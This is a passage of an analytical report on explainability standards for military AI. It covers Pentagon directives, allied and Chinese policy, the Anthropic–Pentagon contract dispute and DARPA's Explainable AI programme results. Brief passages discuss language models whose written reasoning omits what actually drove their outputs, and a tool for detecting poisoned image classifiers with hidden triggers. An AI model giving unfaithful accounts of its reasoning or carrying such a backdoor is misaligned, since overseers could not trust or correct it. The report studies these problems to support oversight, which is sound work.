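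The memo also calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. A serious study of what a large model relies on could easily take longer than that, and its findings might not hold for the next version. Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be right for software that drafts supply orders, but it is much harder to defend for roles where a mistake could escalate a conflict, and the memo does not distinguish between the two.

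The strategy's passage on "responsible AI", which attracted much of the attention, rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. It also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Defense One (2026) gave a broader description, counting responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers the strategy would eliminate. The passage does not withdraw the 2020 principles, though it makes it fairly clear that Hegseth wants officials to give them little weight.

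### The revisions still to come

President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

The order gives some indication of what the update may contain. It requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms, but does not list explainability. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An opaque model could meet both definitions, since engineers can change a network's behaviour by retraining it and officers can switch it off when it misbehaves. The order gives the department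 no reason to keep the word "explainability" in the directive, though the department could do so without contradicting the President.

Congress may move the other way. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Barrier Removal Board could not then waive the process, because it cannot waive a statute. The draft would also forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not its use to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill proposed to ban.

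The same draft would require the military to keep records of a weapon's "target selection data and logic". The munition's data would be easy to store, but unless Congress defined "logic", engineers would probably hand over the network's weights, which don't explain why it selected a target. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* indicates that negotiators from the two chambers were still working on a final bill in late November.

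### Why software that only advises falls outside

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems and expressly excludes unarmed vehicles and aircraft, cyber capabilities, mines, and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover the missile-warning network, the language models in the Maven system, software that counterattacks a hacker, or an unarmed surveillance drone that strays across a border. Most roles in which a wrong output could escalate a conflict fall outside the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

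This boundary has the odd result that the same function can fall inside or outside the directive depending on where the software runs. According to the Department of Defense, a semi-autonomous weapon system can include functions that point out potential targets to operators or rank selected targets. If a drone's own software does this, the directive's design and testing rules apply. If a program at headquarters ranks the same targets and an officer passes the list to the drone's crew, the rules do not cover the program because it is not a weapon system. The 2020 principles still apply to it, since they cover all of the department's AI, but no senior official has to sign off on it.

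Such software can shape a decision before a person sees it, as Jensen and colleagues warned. For this reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the directive to cover decision-support systems. They call for a named individual to be accountable for each engagement, human review of every AI-generated target, and a mandatory legal review of the software. They also want the military to preserve the models' written reasoning so that people can explain and audit the outputs.

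Preserving the reasoning is easy, and it would give investigators of a mistaken strike more to work with than they may have had in Iran. But it would not make the outputs explainable, because models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their outputs, as Young's experiments with hints showed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways partly recognise this, since they also suggest that the department buy only systems whose reasoning is faithful and whose developers declare the limits of their interpretability. No current model's reasoning can be guaranteed to be completely faithful, so the second condition may be more useful for now, because a written declaration of what nobody understands about a model gives the buyer something to act on.

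Military doctrine is moving towards software that does more than advise. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets to describe systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The unpublished document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide any. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be consistent with the guidance, because the passage about AI initiating actions concerns future systems.

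### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

British policy acknowledges opaque models more openly. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence made "understanding" one of its five principles, which requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The ministry concedes that some machine-learning systems are black boxes that nobody can fully explain. For these, it accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people who are formally accountable. A team could therefore comply by testing the radar network thoroughly, without examining its internal workings.

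The ministry's JSP 936 (2024), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turns the principles into instructions and makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow them. Its main advantage over the American directive is that it covers AI throughout the ministry, including software that only advises. The British delegate's suggestion at the UN that weapons be explainable to those who make decisions about them also starts from the person who needs to understand.

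NATO's 2021 AI strategy goes furthest in its wording, with a principle called "explainability and traceability". But the principle requires only that AI applications be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. This is close to the "traceable" principle the United States adopted in 2020. NATO has no authority to approve its members' weapons, so each ally decides what the principle requires of its own forces.

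The State Department launched the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and calls on states to develop military AI with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that are transparent to and auditable by their defence personnel. Its wording closely resembles that of the Pentagon's directive from the same year, but omits the word "explainable". The declaration is not binding, and a state can endorse it without changing how it approves military AI.

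### China's papers and its experts' doubts

China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so its official position is known mostly from diplomatic papers. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as weapons that are lethal, operate without human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations.

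The last characteristic comes closest to opacity, but it describes a weapon that keeps changing after its release. A network with fixed weights would not have this characteristic, however hard it was to explain. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five characteristics, it would cover almost nothing that a military would want. China would allow other autonomous weapons as long as they remain under human control.

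Chinese defence experts have been more worried than these papers suggest. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that many of the writers doubted whether the armed forces could trust AI systems. Their concerns included models whose workings people cannot follow and the risk that errors would escalate a conflict. These are individual views, and complaining about a technology can also be a way to ask for money to improve it. Still, they suggest that Chinese commanders might hesitate to rely on opaque models even without a treaty, for the same reason that supporters of Saltini's moratorium expect states to restrain themselves.

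### A supplier's limits and "any lawful use"

A company might try to keep its model out of roles that the armed forces' rules allow. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to bar the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. On 27 February he directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted the "any lawful use" terms, according to Human Rights Watch.

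Anthropic sued, with mixed results so far. During the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate supply chain risk designation made under a different rule. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it was considering further review.

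The Pentagon's test was whether a use was lawful, and Anthropic's was whether its model was reliable enough for that use. Lawfulness depends mostly on the target, the expected civilian harm and the precautions taken. Reliability is an engineering question, and "any lawful use" leaves it entirely to the buyer. Anthropic had the advantage of knowing its own model's failures. The Pentagon could reply that an elected government should decide how the country fights, and that commanders need to know a supplier will not withdraw a tool during a war. The White House has since ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on.

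Opacity made the dispute harder to settle. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. The Pentagon can't check for this by reading a model's restrictions in its weights, so it has to rely on tests or on trust in the supplier. Governments have a similar reason to worry about hidden errors in a warning network, whoever built the network.

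### Room for judgment, or permission for anything

There is a good case for flexible principles, because armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from sorting spare parts to recognising warships, and no single standard of explanation would suit them all. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure explainability, so a fixed threshold set today could exclude useful systems and admit bad ones with persuasive explanations. A principle can also become stricter as methods improve, without renegotiation. Directive 3000.09 already ties its requirements to the consequences of failure, much as Boothby recommends.

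Critics answer that "appropriate" means whatever the official in charge wants. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School argued that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. That seems too harsh for weapons that need senior review, since the review takes time and any one of three officials can refuse. But the clinic and Human Rights Watch had a stronger point when they asked the department to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. Without access to the reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected a weapon because nobody could explain it.

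In an audit published in October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about the six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 department memo. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

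The audit's sample of ten projects was small, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also have less force than a directive, since they come from a memo and not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, pointed out. The staff shortage is more worrying. The office that helps teach the Pentagon about responsible AI was allowed to hire 10 people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts and had little prospect of filling the rest. The 2027 budget request would also cut the operational test office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported, although the Senate's draft bill would give that office more to do.

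A flexible standard needs people with the time, expertise and authority to apply it, and the Pentagon has been reducing all three. Congress or the department could keep the standard flexible but make the procedure stricter. For any opaque model in an escalation-sensitive role, including one that only gives advice, a named official would have to record what explanation was available, why it was good enough for that role and what evidence made up for the gaps. Officials could still approve a model that nobody can explain, but an inspector or a congressional committee could ask to see their written reasons.

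## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

An official who has to record why an opaque model is good enough for its role needs a way to find out what the model relies on. The Pentagon funded research on this years before Directive 3000.09 mentioned explanation. In May 2017 its Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme on explainable AI (XAI). Eleven teams built systems that explained their outputs and tested them on thousands of people.

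### The users and their questions

David Gunning, the DARPA manager in charge, presented the programme to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). He argued that machine learning would be of limited use to the armed forces if it could not explain its decisions to its users. He listed six things a user should know: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. The last was optional and would earn teams "extra credit".

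In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe two typical users. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches huge amounts of data, and must decide which to investigate further. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions in order to use it properly on later missions. The programme was not aimed at the lawyers and senior officials who decide whether the armed forces may have the system.

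Only the first two of the six questions are about reasons. Knowing when a system succeeds, when it fails and when to trust it is closer to predicting its behaviour, which people can sometimes learn to do without an explanation. DARPA's definition of explainable AI was similarly broad and included conveying how a system will behave in future. That breadth makes sense for an operator, but it also means a good result in the programme does not necessarily show that anyone understood why a model produced its outputs.

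The programme also assumed that more accurate models tend to be harder to explain. Gunning's graph ranked deep learning highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, and ranked decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions, the opposite way. Gunning labelled the graph "notional" because it showed an expectation rather than measurements. DARPA wanted new techniques that would be easier to explain and still highly accurate.

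### How DARPA organised the work

Each of the eleven teams had to produce an explainable model and an interface that presented the explanations to users. Gunning expected each team to cost $800,000 to $2 million a year, or $35 million to $88 million for eleven teams over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. Its members included Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and William Clancey, according to Clancey in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

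DARPA considered three technical strategies. Researchers could build models that people can read, such as decision trees. They could experiment on an opaque model from outside and infer a simpler one that behaves similarly, which DARPA called "model induction". Or they could modify a neural network so that it learned recognisable features or was paired with a way to generate explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) illustrates the third strategy with a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and adds that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown.

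The woodpecker sentence has the same weakness as a language model's written reasons. Gunning and Aha mention training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the first network used. Such an explanation could describe the bird correctly even if the first network had relied on the tree behind it.

Each team worked on one or both of two problems. In the first, software had to classify events in video and other media, such as two trucks being loaded, and an analyst decided which findings to pursue. In the second, a simulated drone or other agent learned to carry out missions. It explained its behaviour in an after-action review, and an operator then decided which tasks to give it in future. The second problem therefore tested explanations given between missions, when there is time to study them, and not whether an explanation could help someone like a Patriot operator,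 who has ten seconds to intervene.

The teams mostly worked with public substitutes for military data, including photographs, driving simulators and video games. Each team chose its own test problem for the first phase, so their results are hard to compare.

Gunning and Aha concluded that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked, though they thought automatic measurement would be convenient. Teams were to compare users who received explanations with users who received none or only partial ones, and with users of a conventional system. The psychologists helped to define what to measure. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates the quality of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system, whether they trust it appropriately, and how well the person and the system perform together. This is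 useful because a user can be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand the system. However, none of the measures directly tests whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its output.

### Marking the pixels that mattered

*RISE* (2018) described one of the programme's best-known methods, a way to make a saliency map without looking inside the model. A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the areas that most influenced a model's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko wrote the paper at Boston University, which belonged to the team led by the University of California, Berkeley.

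The program covers random parts of the image, runs the model on what is left and records the score. It repeats this many times with different random masks. A pixel is important if the score tends to be high when the pixel is visible:

importance of a pixel ≈ (1 / (p × N)) × Σ (score with mask i × visibility of the pixel in mask i)

N is the number of masks, p is the average visibility of a pixel, and the visibility in each mask runs from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible).

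Suppose a classifier reports a truck in an aerial photograph, and we divide the photograph into quarters A, B, C and D. Four masks each leave two quarters visible. The score for "truck" is 0.9 with A and B visible, 0.8 with A and C, 0.2 with B and D, and 0.1 with C and D. Each quarter is visible in two masks, and its importance is the average of those two scores, which gives 0.85 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.15 for D. Quarter A matters most. B may get more credit than it deserves because it appeared with A in a high-scoring mask, and using many more masks reduces this effect.

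The real method starts with coarse random grids, because choosing every pixel independently would create far too many possible masks. It then enlarges the grids with soft edges, since sharp edges could distort the model's output, and shifts them by random amounts.

In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a widely used classifier found both sheep and a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the researchers suggested that the training data may have included few black sheep. An engineer could check for that gap and correct it. An analyst could use the same method on a supplier's model without access to its weights. Grad-CAM, another saliency method the teams used, needs that access because it combines the activity of units inside the network with measurements of how strongly they affect the score.

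A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features of those parts the model used. If the map highlights the front of the truck, the model may have responded to its shape, its colour or a shadow on the bonnet. The officer would have to guess which, and a plausible guess could be wrong.

Petsiuk and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of judging these maps against the areas that people consider important. A model might recognise a car partly from the road beneath it. A map that highlighted the road would then be correct, but a human judge would mark it down. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance. If the map is right, the model's score should fall quickly. They also tried the reverse, adding the important pixels to a blurred image and checking how quickly the score rises.

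These tests come much closer to measuring faithfulness than asking people whether they like a map. They have a weakness of their own, since an image with pieces missing looks unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note that when an oval patch of an image appears on a plain background, the model may report a balloon. (Saliency maps have since done badly in some other tests.)

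### Copying a network into a decision tree

Another approach explains a network through a simpler model that does nearly the same thing. Engineers often use a decision tree as the simpler model and call the copying process distillation. The Texas A&M team called its version "mimic learning" and, according to Gunning and Aha, combined deep models for prediction with simpler ones for explanation.

To distil the missile-warning network, engineers would run many radar tracks through it and record its outputs. They would then train a decision tree to reproduce those outputs, whether or not they were correct. The tree might first test whether the object is travelling faster than 1,400 metres per second, then whether it is above 28 kilometres, and so on until it reaches "missile" or "not a missile". Finally, the engineers would measure how often the tree and the network agree on tracks that were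 not used to train either.

The tree gives the kind of global explanation that approval officials need, and an officer could follow any path through it. But it describes the network accurately only where their outputs match, and a tree small enough to read will usually miss some of what a large network does.

Even a tree that copies the network closely could miss the network's most dangerous error. If the two agree in 99.9% of hourly checks, they disagree in 100 of every 100,000. In the earlier example, the network raised one false alarm per 100,000 checks, and that alarm could easily be among the disagreements. The tree would then describe the network's routine behaviour almost perfectly but leave out the false alarm, which might start a war.

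Engineers could instead deploy the tree and discard the network. The explanation would be completely faithful, because the tree would be making the decisions. Whether this is sensible depends on how much less accurate the tree is than the network.

### Examples chosen to teach

The Rutgers University team explained a model's output by showing examples from its training data. The team treated explanation as teaching and used a second program to represent the student.

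Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, applied this to an image classifier. Suppose the classifier looks at a photograph of a barn with a weathervane and calls it a flagpole. The teaching program considers sets of four training images, two of barns and two of flagpoles. For each set, it estimates how likely the simulated student would be to call the new photograph a flagpole after studying those four. The higher this probability, the more likely the program is to show the set to the user:

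probability of choosing a set ∝ probability that the student, given that set, repeats the classifier's answer

Participants in the experiment had to predict which of two labels the classifier had given each photograph. The 76 people who saw no explanations predicted correctly 49.8% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The 66 who saw the examples and saliency maps predicted correctly 55.0% of the time.

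Explanations helped people predict the classifier's mistakes but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, and they predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Explanations made them more suspicious, and they predicted 79% of its correct answers and 44% of its mistakes.

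Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the classifier is wrong. For the experiment, Yang and colleagues chose twice as many mistakes as correct answers. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, people would predict its answers correctly about 80% of the time without explanations and 75% with them. Explanations would lower overall accuracy if the classifier was right more than about 64% of the time. They could still be worthwhile if missing a mistake was much worse than doubting a correct answer, as it would be before a missile launch.

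Another problem is that people may have made better predictions without understanding the classifier. The teaching program knew the classifier's answer and chose examples that would lead people towards it, so people may have picked up a hint about one photograph without learning how the classifier would treat the next. The method also does not require the chosen examples to have influenced the classifier during training.

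### Explaining an agent in a strategy game

Oregon State University's team worked on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards. Such an agent usually estimates the total reward that would follow each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Because each estimate is a single number, a user cannot tell which expected rewards and penalties it combines.

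Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, split the number into parts. They built a simple game in which a tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for harming friendly forts and towns. They trained a separate neural network to predict each of six kinds of reward, and the agent added up the six predictions:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

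Here s is the situation, a is the action and each Q is a prediction of future reward. The interface showed the parts as bars. The example below uses invented numbers to show how two attacks might compare, and leaves out the two kinds of reward that are zero.

| Predicted effect on future score | Attack the fort | Attack the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemy forts | +30 | +5 |
| Destroying enemy forts | +90 | +20 |
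| Damage to friendly forts | −15 | −10 |
| Damage to towns | −45 | −5 |
| Total | +60 | +10 |

The agent attacks the fort, and the bars show that it does so despite expecting much more damage to towns. An operator might want to know that before giving it another mission. The bars are also more faithful than most post-hoc explanations because they are the numbers the agent uses to choose. They do not explain why the network predicted −45, so Anderson and colleagues added saliency maps, which they made by changing one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much each prediction moved.

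The researchers tested the explanations on 124 students who had not studied computer science or AI. One group saw the reward bars, one the saliency maps, one both and one neither. At each of 14 points in the game, the students predicted which of four targets the agent would attack and then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

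Students who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither, but neither kind alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The reward bars also revealed that the agent had wrongly learned to expect penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Eight students noticed this flaw, all of whom had seen the bars. The flaw did not show in the agent's behaviour, so a tester who watched only its moves would probably have missed it.

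The accuracy of the students' predictions varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere when it could have protected a friend, most students in every group guessed wrong. At three of the 14 decision points, the students with both kinds of explanation were the least accurate and those with none were the most accurate. Some tried to consider everything on the screen and got confused. The group with both kinds of explanation also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined, although students had eight minutes for most decisions.

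### An agent with nothing to explain

The company Charles River Analytics found a problem more basic than how to present explanations. It trained an agent to play Amidar, an old Atari game in which the player moves around a board and avoids enemies. The agent usually completed most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies with some skill. The researchers wanted explanations such as "it turned west to avoid the enemy, and would have gone straight on otherwise".

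They could not get sensible ones. The agent's score collapsed when they removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) says the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning any general rule, and compares it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do if the scene changes.

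This may be the programme's most useful finding for anyone who has to approve a military system. The agent looked competent in ordinary tests, and the researchers found the fault when they tried to explain its decisions. To explain a decision, they had to ask what the agent would have done if one thing had been different, which led them to tests they had not otherwise run. A tester with no interest in explanations could also have found the fault by changing the board.

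For agents that did behave consistently, the team built a separate causal model that described each situation in terms a player would use, such as the number of enemies or a soldier's health. The researchers changed one of these at a time and recorded what the agent did, to work out which changes would have altered its decision. There were usually many, and choosing among them was difficult. Druce and colleagues compare the problem to explaining why some flowers died. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, and also if the Queen of England had, but people consider only the gardener's failure relevant. Nobody has found a general way to automate that judgement, so a short explanation may leave out the factor the user most needs.

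The team then tested its explanations in StarCraft II, a strategy game. Participants defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group over to an AI. They played first alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its earlier moves. Studying the explanations improved participants' scores and their understanding of the AI, and the researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Participants became better at deciding when to use the AI, and some positioned their own soldiers to keep it out of situations where it failed.

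This result is stronger than most in the programme because the study measured how well people and the AI performed together. However, the conditions were favourable. The researchers had built simple faults into the AI, such as failing whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. Its failures therefore had a short, true explanation, which a real network's failures may not have. Participants also received a tutorial, read explanations aloud and discussed them with an experimenter. An earlier version with a more complex game had limited success because an hour was too short to cover everything the AI might do.

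Even with this help, some people still held false ideas about the AI. Several decided after a few failures that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it, because no human would fail in that way. Some described the AI as overwhelmed or scared. An officer could likewise dismiss a warning network after one false alarm, or assume that it would be cautious where a person would be.

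### When practice taught people more

Georgia Tech researchers on the team led by Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, found a case in which explanations did not help people predict what an AI program would do. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested 280 online workers on a program that answers questions about photographs. The workers had to predict either whether the program would answer correctly or exactly what it would answer.

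Some workers saw the program's response after each of 50 practice photographs. In the test that followed, they correctly predicted whether the program would succeed or fail about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for workers who had received no feedback. They predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those without feedback. The researchers also tried showing workers the program's confidence, maps of the areas it attended to, and Grad-CAM maps. None of these made a statistically significant difference, with or without the practice. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that were not there.

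This supports Wood's comparison with dog handlers. But the practice and test photographs came from the same collection, whereas a warning officer has no collection of real attacks to practise on. Practice is likely to work best on routine tasks, where an explanation is also least necessary.

Other results were more encouraging. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports that explanations did help people predict when a program of this kind would answer wrongly. The difference may lie in the type of explanation or in how people used it. In *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* (2021), Ferguson, Batra and colleagues looked back on the Raytheon BBN project and found that fixed explanations displayed next to an answer had only limited benefits. They changed their approach after noticing that other teams were getting better results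 when users could interact with explanations.

*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which people assessed an AI using the same explanations. Some followed a structured procedure, an after-action review, and others did not. The explanations were significantly more effective with the review. A rule that requires a system to display an explanation but does not specify how people should study it could therefore achieve very little.

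### What became of the trade-off

Some of the programme's results suggest that explanation methods can improve accuracy, and it did not establish that accuracy and explainability always conflict. Matt Turek of DARPA presented one such result in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Guided Zoom, a technique from Berkeley, uses a method first developed for explanation to find the part of an image behind a classifier's decision. It compares that evidence with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can change the answer if the two do not match. Checking the classifier's reasons in this way produced modest gains in accuracy, from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

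*Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article, argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones on data that fit in a table. A radar track described by its speed, height and direction would fit in a table, so a readable warning model might lose little or no accuracy. Raw video is harder for readable models, because no single pixel has a meaning that a person could put in a rule.

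Post-hoc explanations leave the original model and its accuracy unchanged, but they still involve a trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness to the model. The distilled tree, for example, becomes less faithful as engineers make it short enough to read. A developer who claims to offer both full accuracy and a simple explanation should have to show how often the explanation disagrees with the model.

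Druce and colleagues suggest that it is better to compare the results people achieve with each system. They think a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI may form a better team with its users than a more capable one they cannot follow. In an invented example, an opaque network detects 99% of threats, but its operators wrongly overrule one detection in ten, so about 89% of threats get a response. A readable model that detects 95% would do better, at about 93%, if its operators wrongly overruled only one detection in fifty. The armed forces could measure the real figures in exercises.

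### DARPA's verdict and what it delivered

By the time of Turek's presentation, about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them did an experiment on their own, many online, and researchers supervised the other 1,900. Turek concluded that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, but that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need help. Turek also concluded that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong and in unusual cases, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse.

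The conclusion about errors fits the Rutgers results and supports the case for explanation, whose supporters worry most about errors in unusual cases. The conclusion about effort weakens that case, because a crisis leaves little time for interpretation. An explanation would have to be simple enough to use quickly and detailed enough to expose an unusual error, and the programme's studies do not show that this is possible.

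The conclusion about preference deserves less weight. Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as separate from understanding and performance, so users may prefer explanations that do not help them. The psychologists also wanted to know whether trust was appropriate, meaning people relied on a system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. Turek reported that letting users advise a self-driving system increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. By the psychologists' standard, that is an improvement only if the extra trust was warranted.

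The programme also produced tools for people who inspect models. Carnegie Mellon University built one for finding "poisoned" classifiers, which give a wrong answer when they encounter a hidden trigger planted by an attacker. The tool generates altered images that a person can search for possible triggers, then the person tests the most likely ones. As of September 2020, people using the tool did better than existing automated detectors. The researchers also found that an attacker can exploit a poisoned classifier without the exact trigger, so if one country planted a trigger in a military classifier, other countries might be able to exploit the same weakness. This work is directly relevant to Saltini's concern about data poisoning, although it involved ordinary image classifiers, not warning systems.

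It is harder to say what soldiers or intelligence analysts received. On its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page, written while the research was under way, DARPA promised a library of software modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. Turek's examples of collaboration were work with GE Healthcare on explaining diagnoses of collapsed lungs and with TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme on poisoned models. Neither DARPA's page nor Turek's slides names a weapon, warning system or military command that adopted the programme's tools.

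They also do not mention any approval decision based on the tools. Oregon State's project came closest, since Gunning and Aha describe it as a way for test pilots to examine an agent before accepting it, but its published experiment used students and a purpose-built game. To support an approval, someone would have had to repeat the experiment with military testers and a real system, and show that testers who had the explanations made better decisions about whether to accept it.

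## Tests of whether explanations are true and whether they help

An official who approves a system because of an explanation relies on that explanation both to describe what the model really does and to help people make better decisions. DARPA's user studies mostly tested whether explanations helped people. Accuracy and usefulness can conflict, because an explanation short enough to use often omits something important. This makes it hard to turn "explainable" into a standard that a weapon or warning system could pass or fail.

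### Two rules with the same explanation

Suppose a missile alarm receives two yes-or-no signals. The first is "yes" when a satellite detects heat that could come from an engine, and the second is "yes" when a radar detects an object moving at missile speed. Engineers could program the alarm to sound only when both signals are "yes" (the "both" rule) or when at least one is (the "either" rule). The output is 1 if the alarm sounds and 0 otherwise.

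One night both signals are present and the alarm sounds. The officer on watch wants to know how much each signal contributed. A common answer uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a result among the things that produced it. The calculation starts with no signals, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each addition. A signal's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. With two signals there are only two orders:

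value of heat = ½ × [v(heat) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(speed)]

Here v is the output when only the signals in brackets are present.

| | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither signal | 0 | 0 |
| Output with heat only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with speed only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with both signals | 1 | 1 |
| Change when heat comes first | 0 | 1 |
| Change when heat comes second | 1 | 0 |
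| Shapley value of heat | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of speed | ½ | ½ |

The arithmetic is exact, but the two alarms give the officer the same two halves, so the officer cannot tell from the explanation whether to worry about a false alarm or a missed attack. If sunlight on high clouds makes the satellite report heat, as in September 1983, the "either" rule raises a false alarm and the "both" rule does not. If the radar breaks down and reports nothing during a real attack, the "both" rule misses the attack and the "either" rule catches it.

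A more specific question does. The officer could ask whether the alarm would still have sounded without the heat signal. Under the "either" rule it would, and under the "both" rule it would not. Another solution is to add a number for how the signals interact:

interaction = v(both) − v(heat) − v(speed) + v(neither)

This gives +1 for the "both" rule, where neither signal is enough alone, and −1 for the "either" rule, where one signal is enough.

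Interaction terms solve the problem for two signals but become unreadable as more signals are added. An alarm with 20 signals has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million possible combinations in all. *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes this point about Shapley methods in general. These methods describe a model faithfully only if they include interactions as large as the model's largest, and by then the explanation is too complex for people to understand. Tran (2026) sees the same conflict between readability and faithfulness across the field in *Brokerage in the Black Box*.

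### When attributions are no better than guessing

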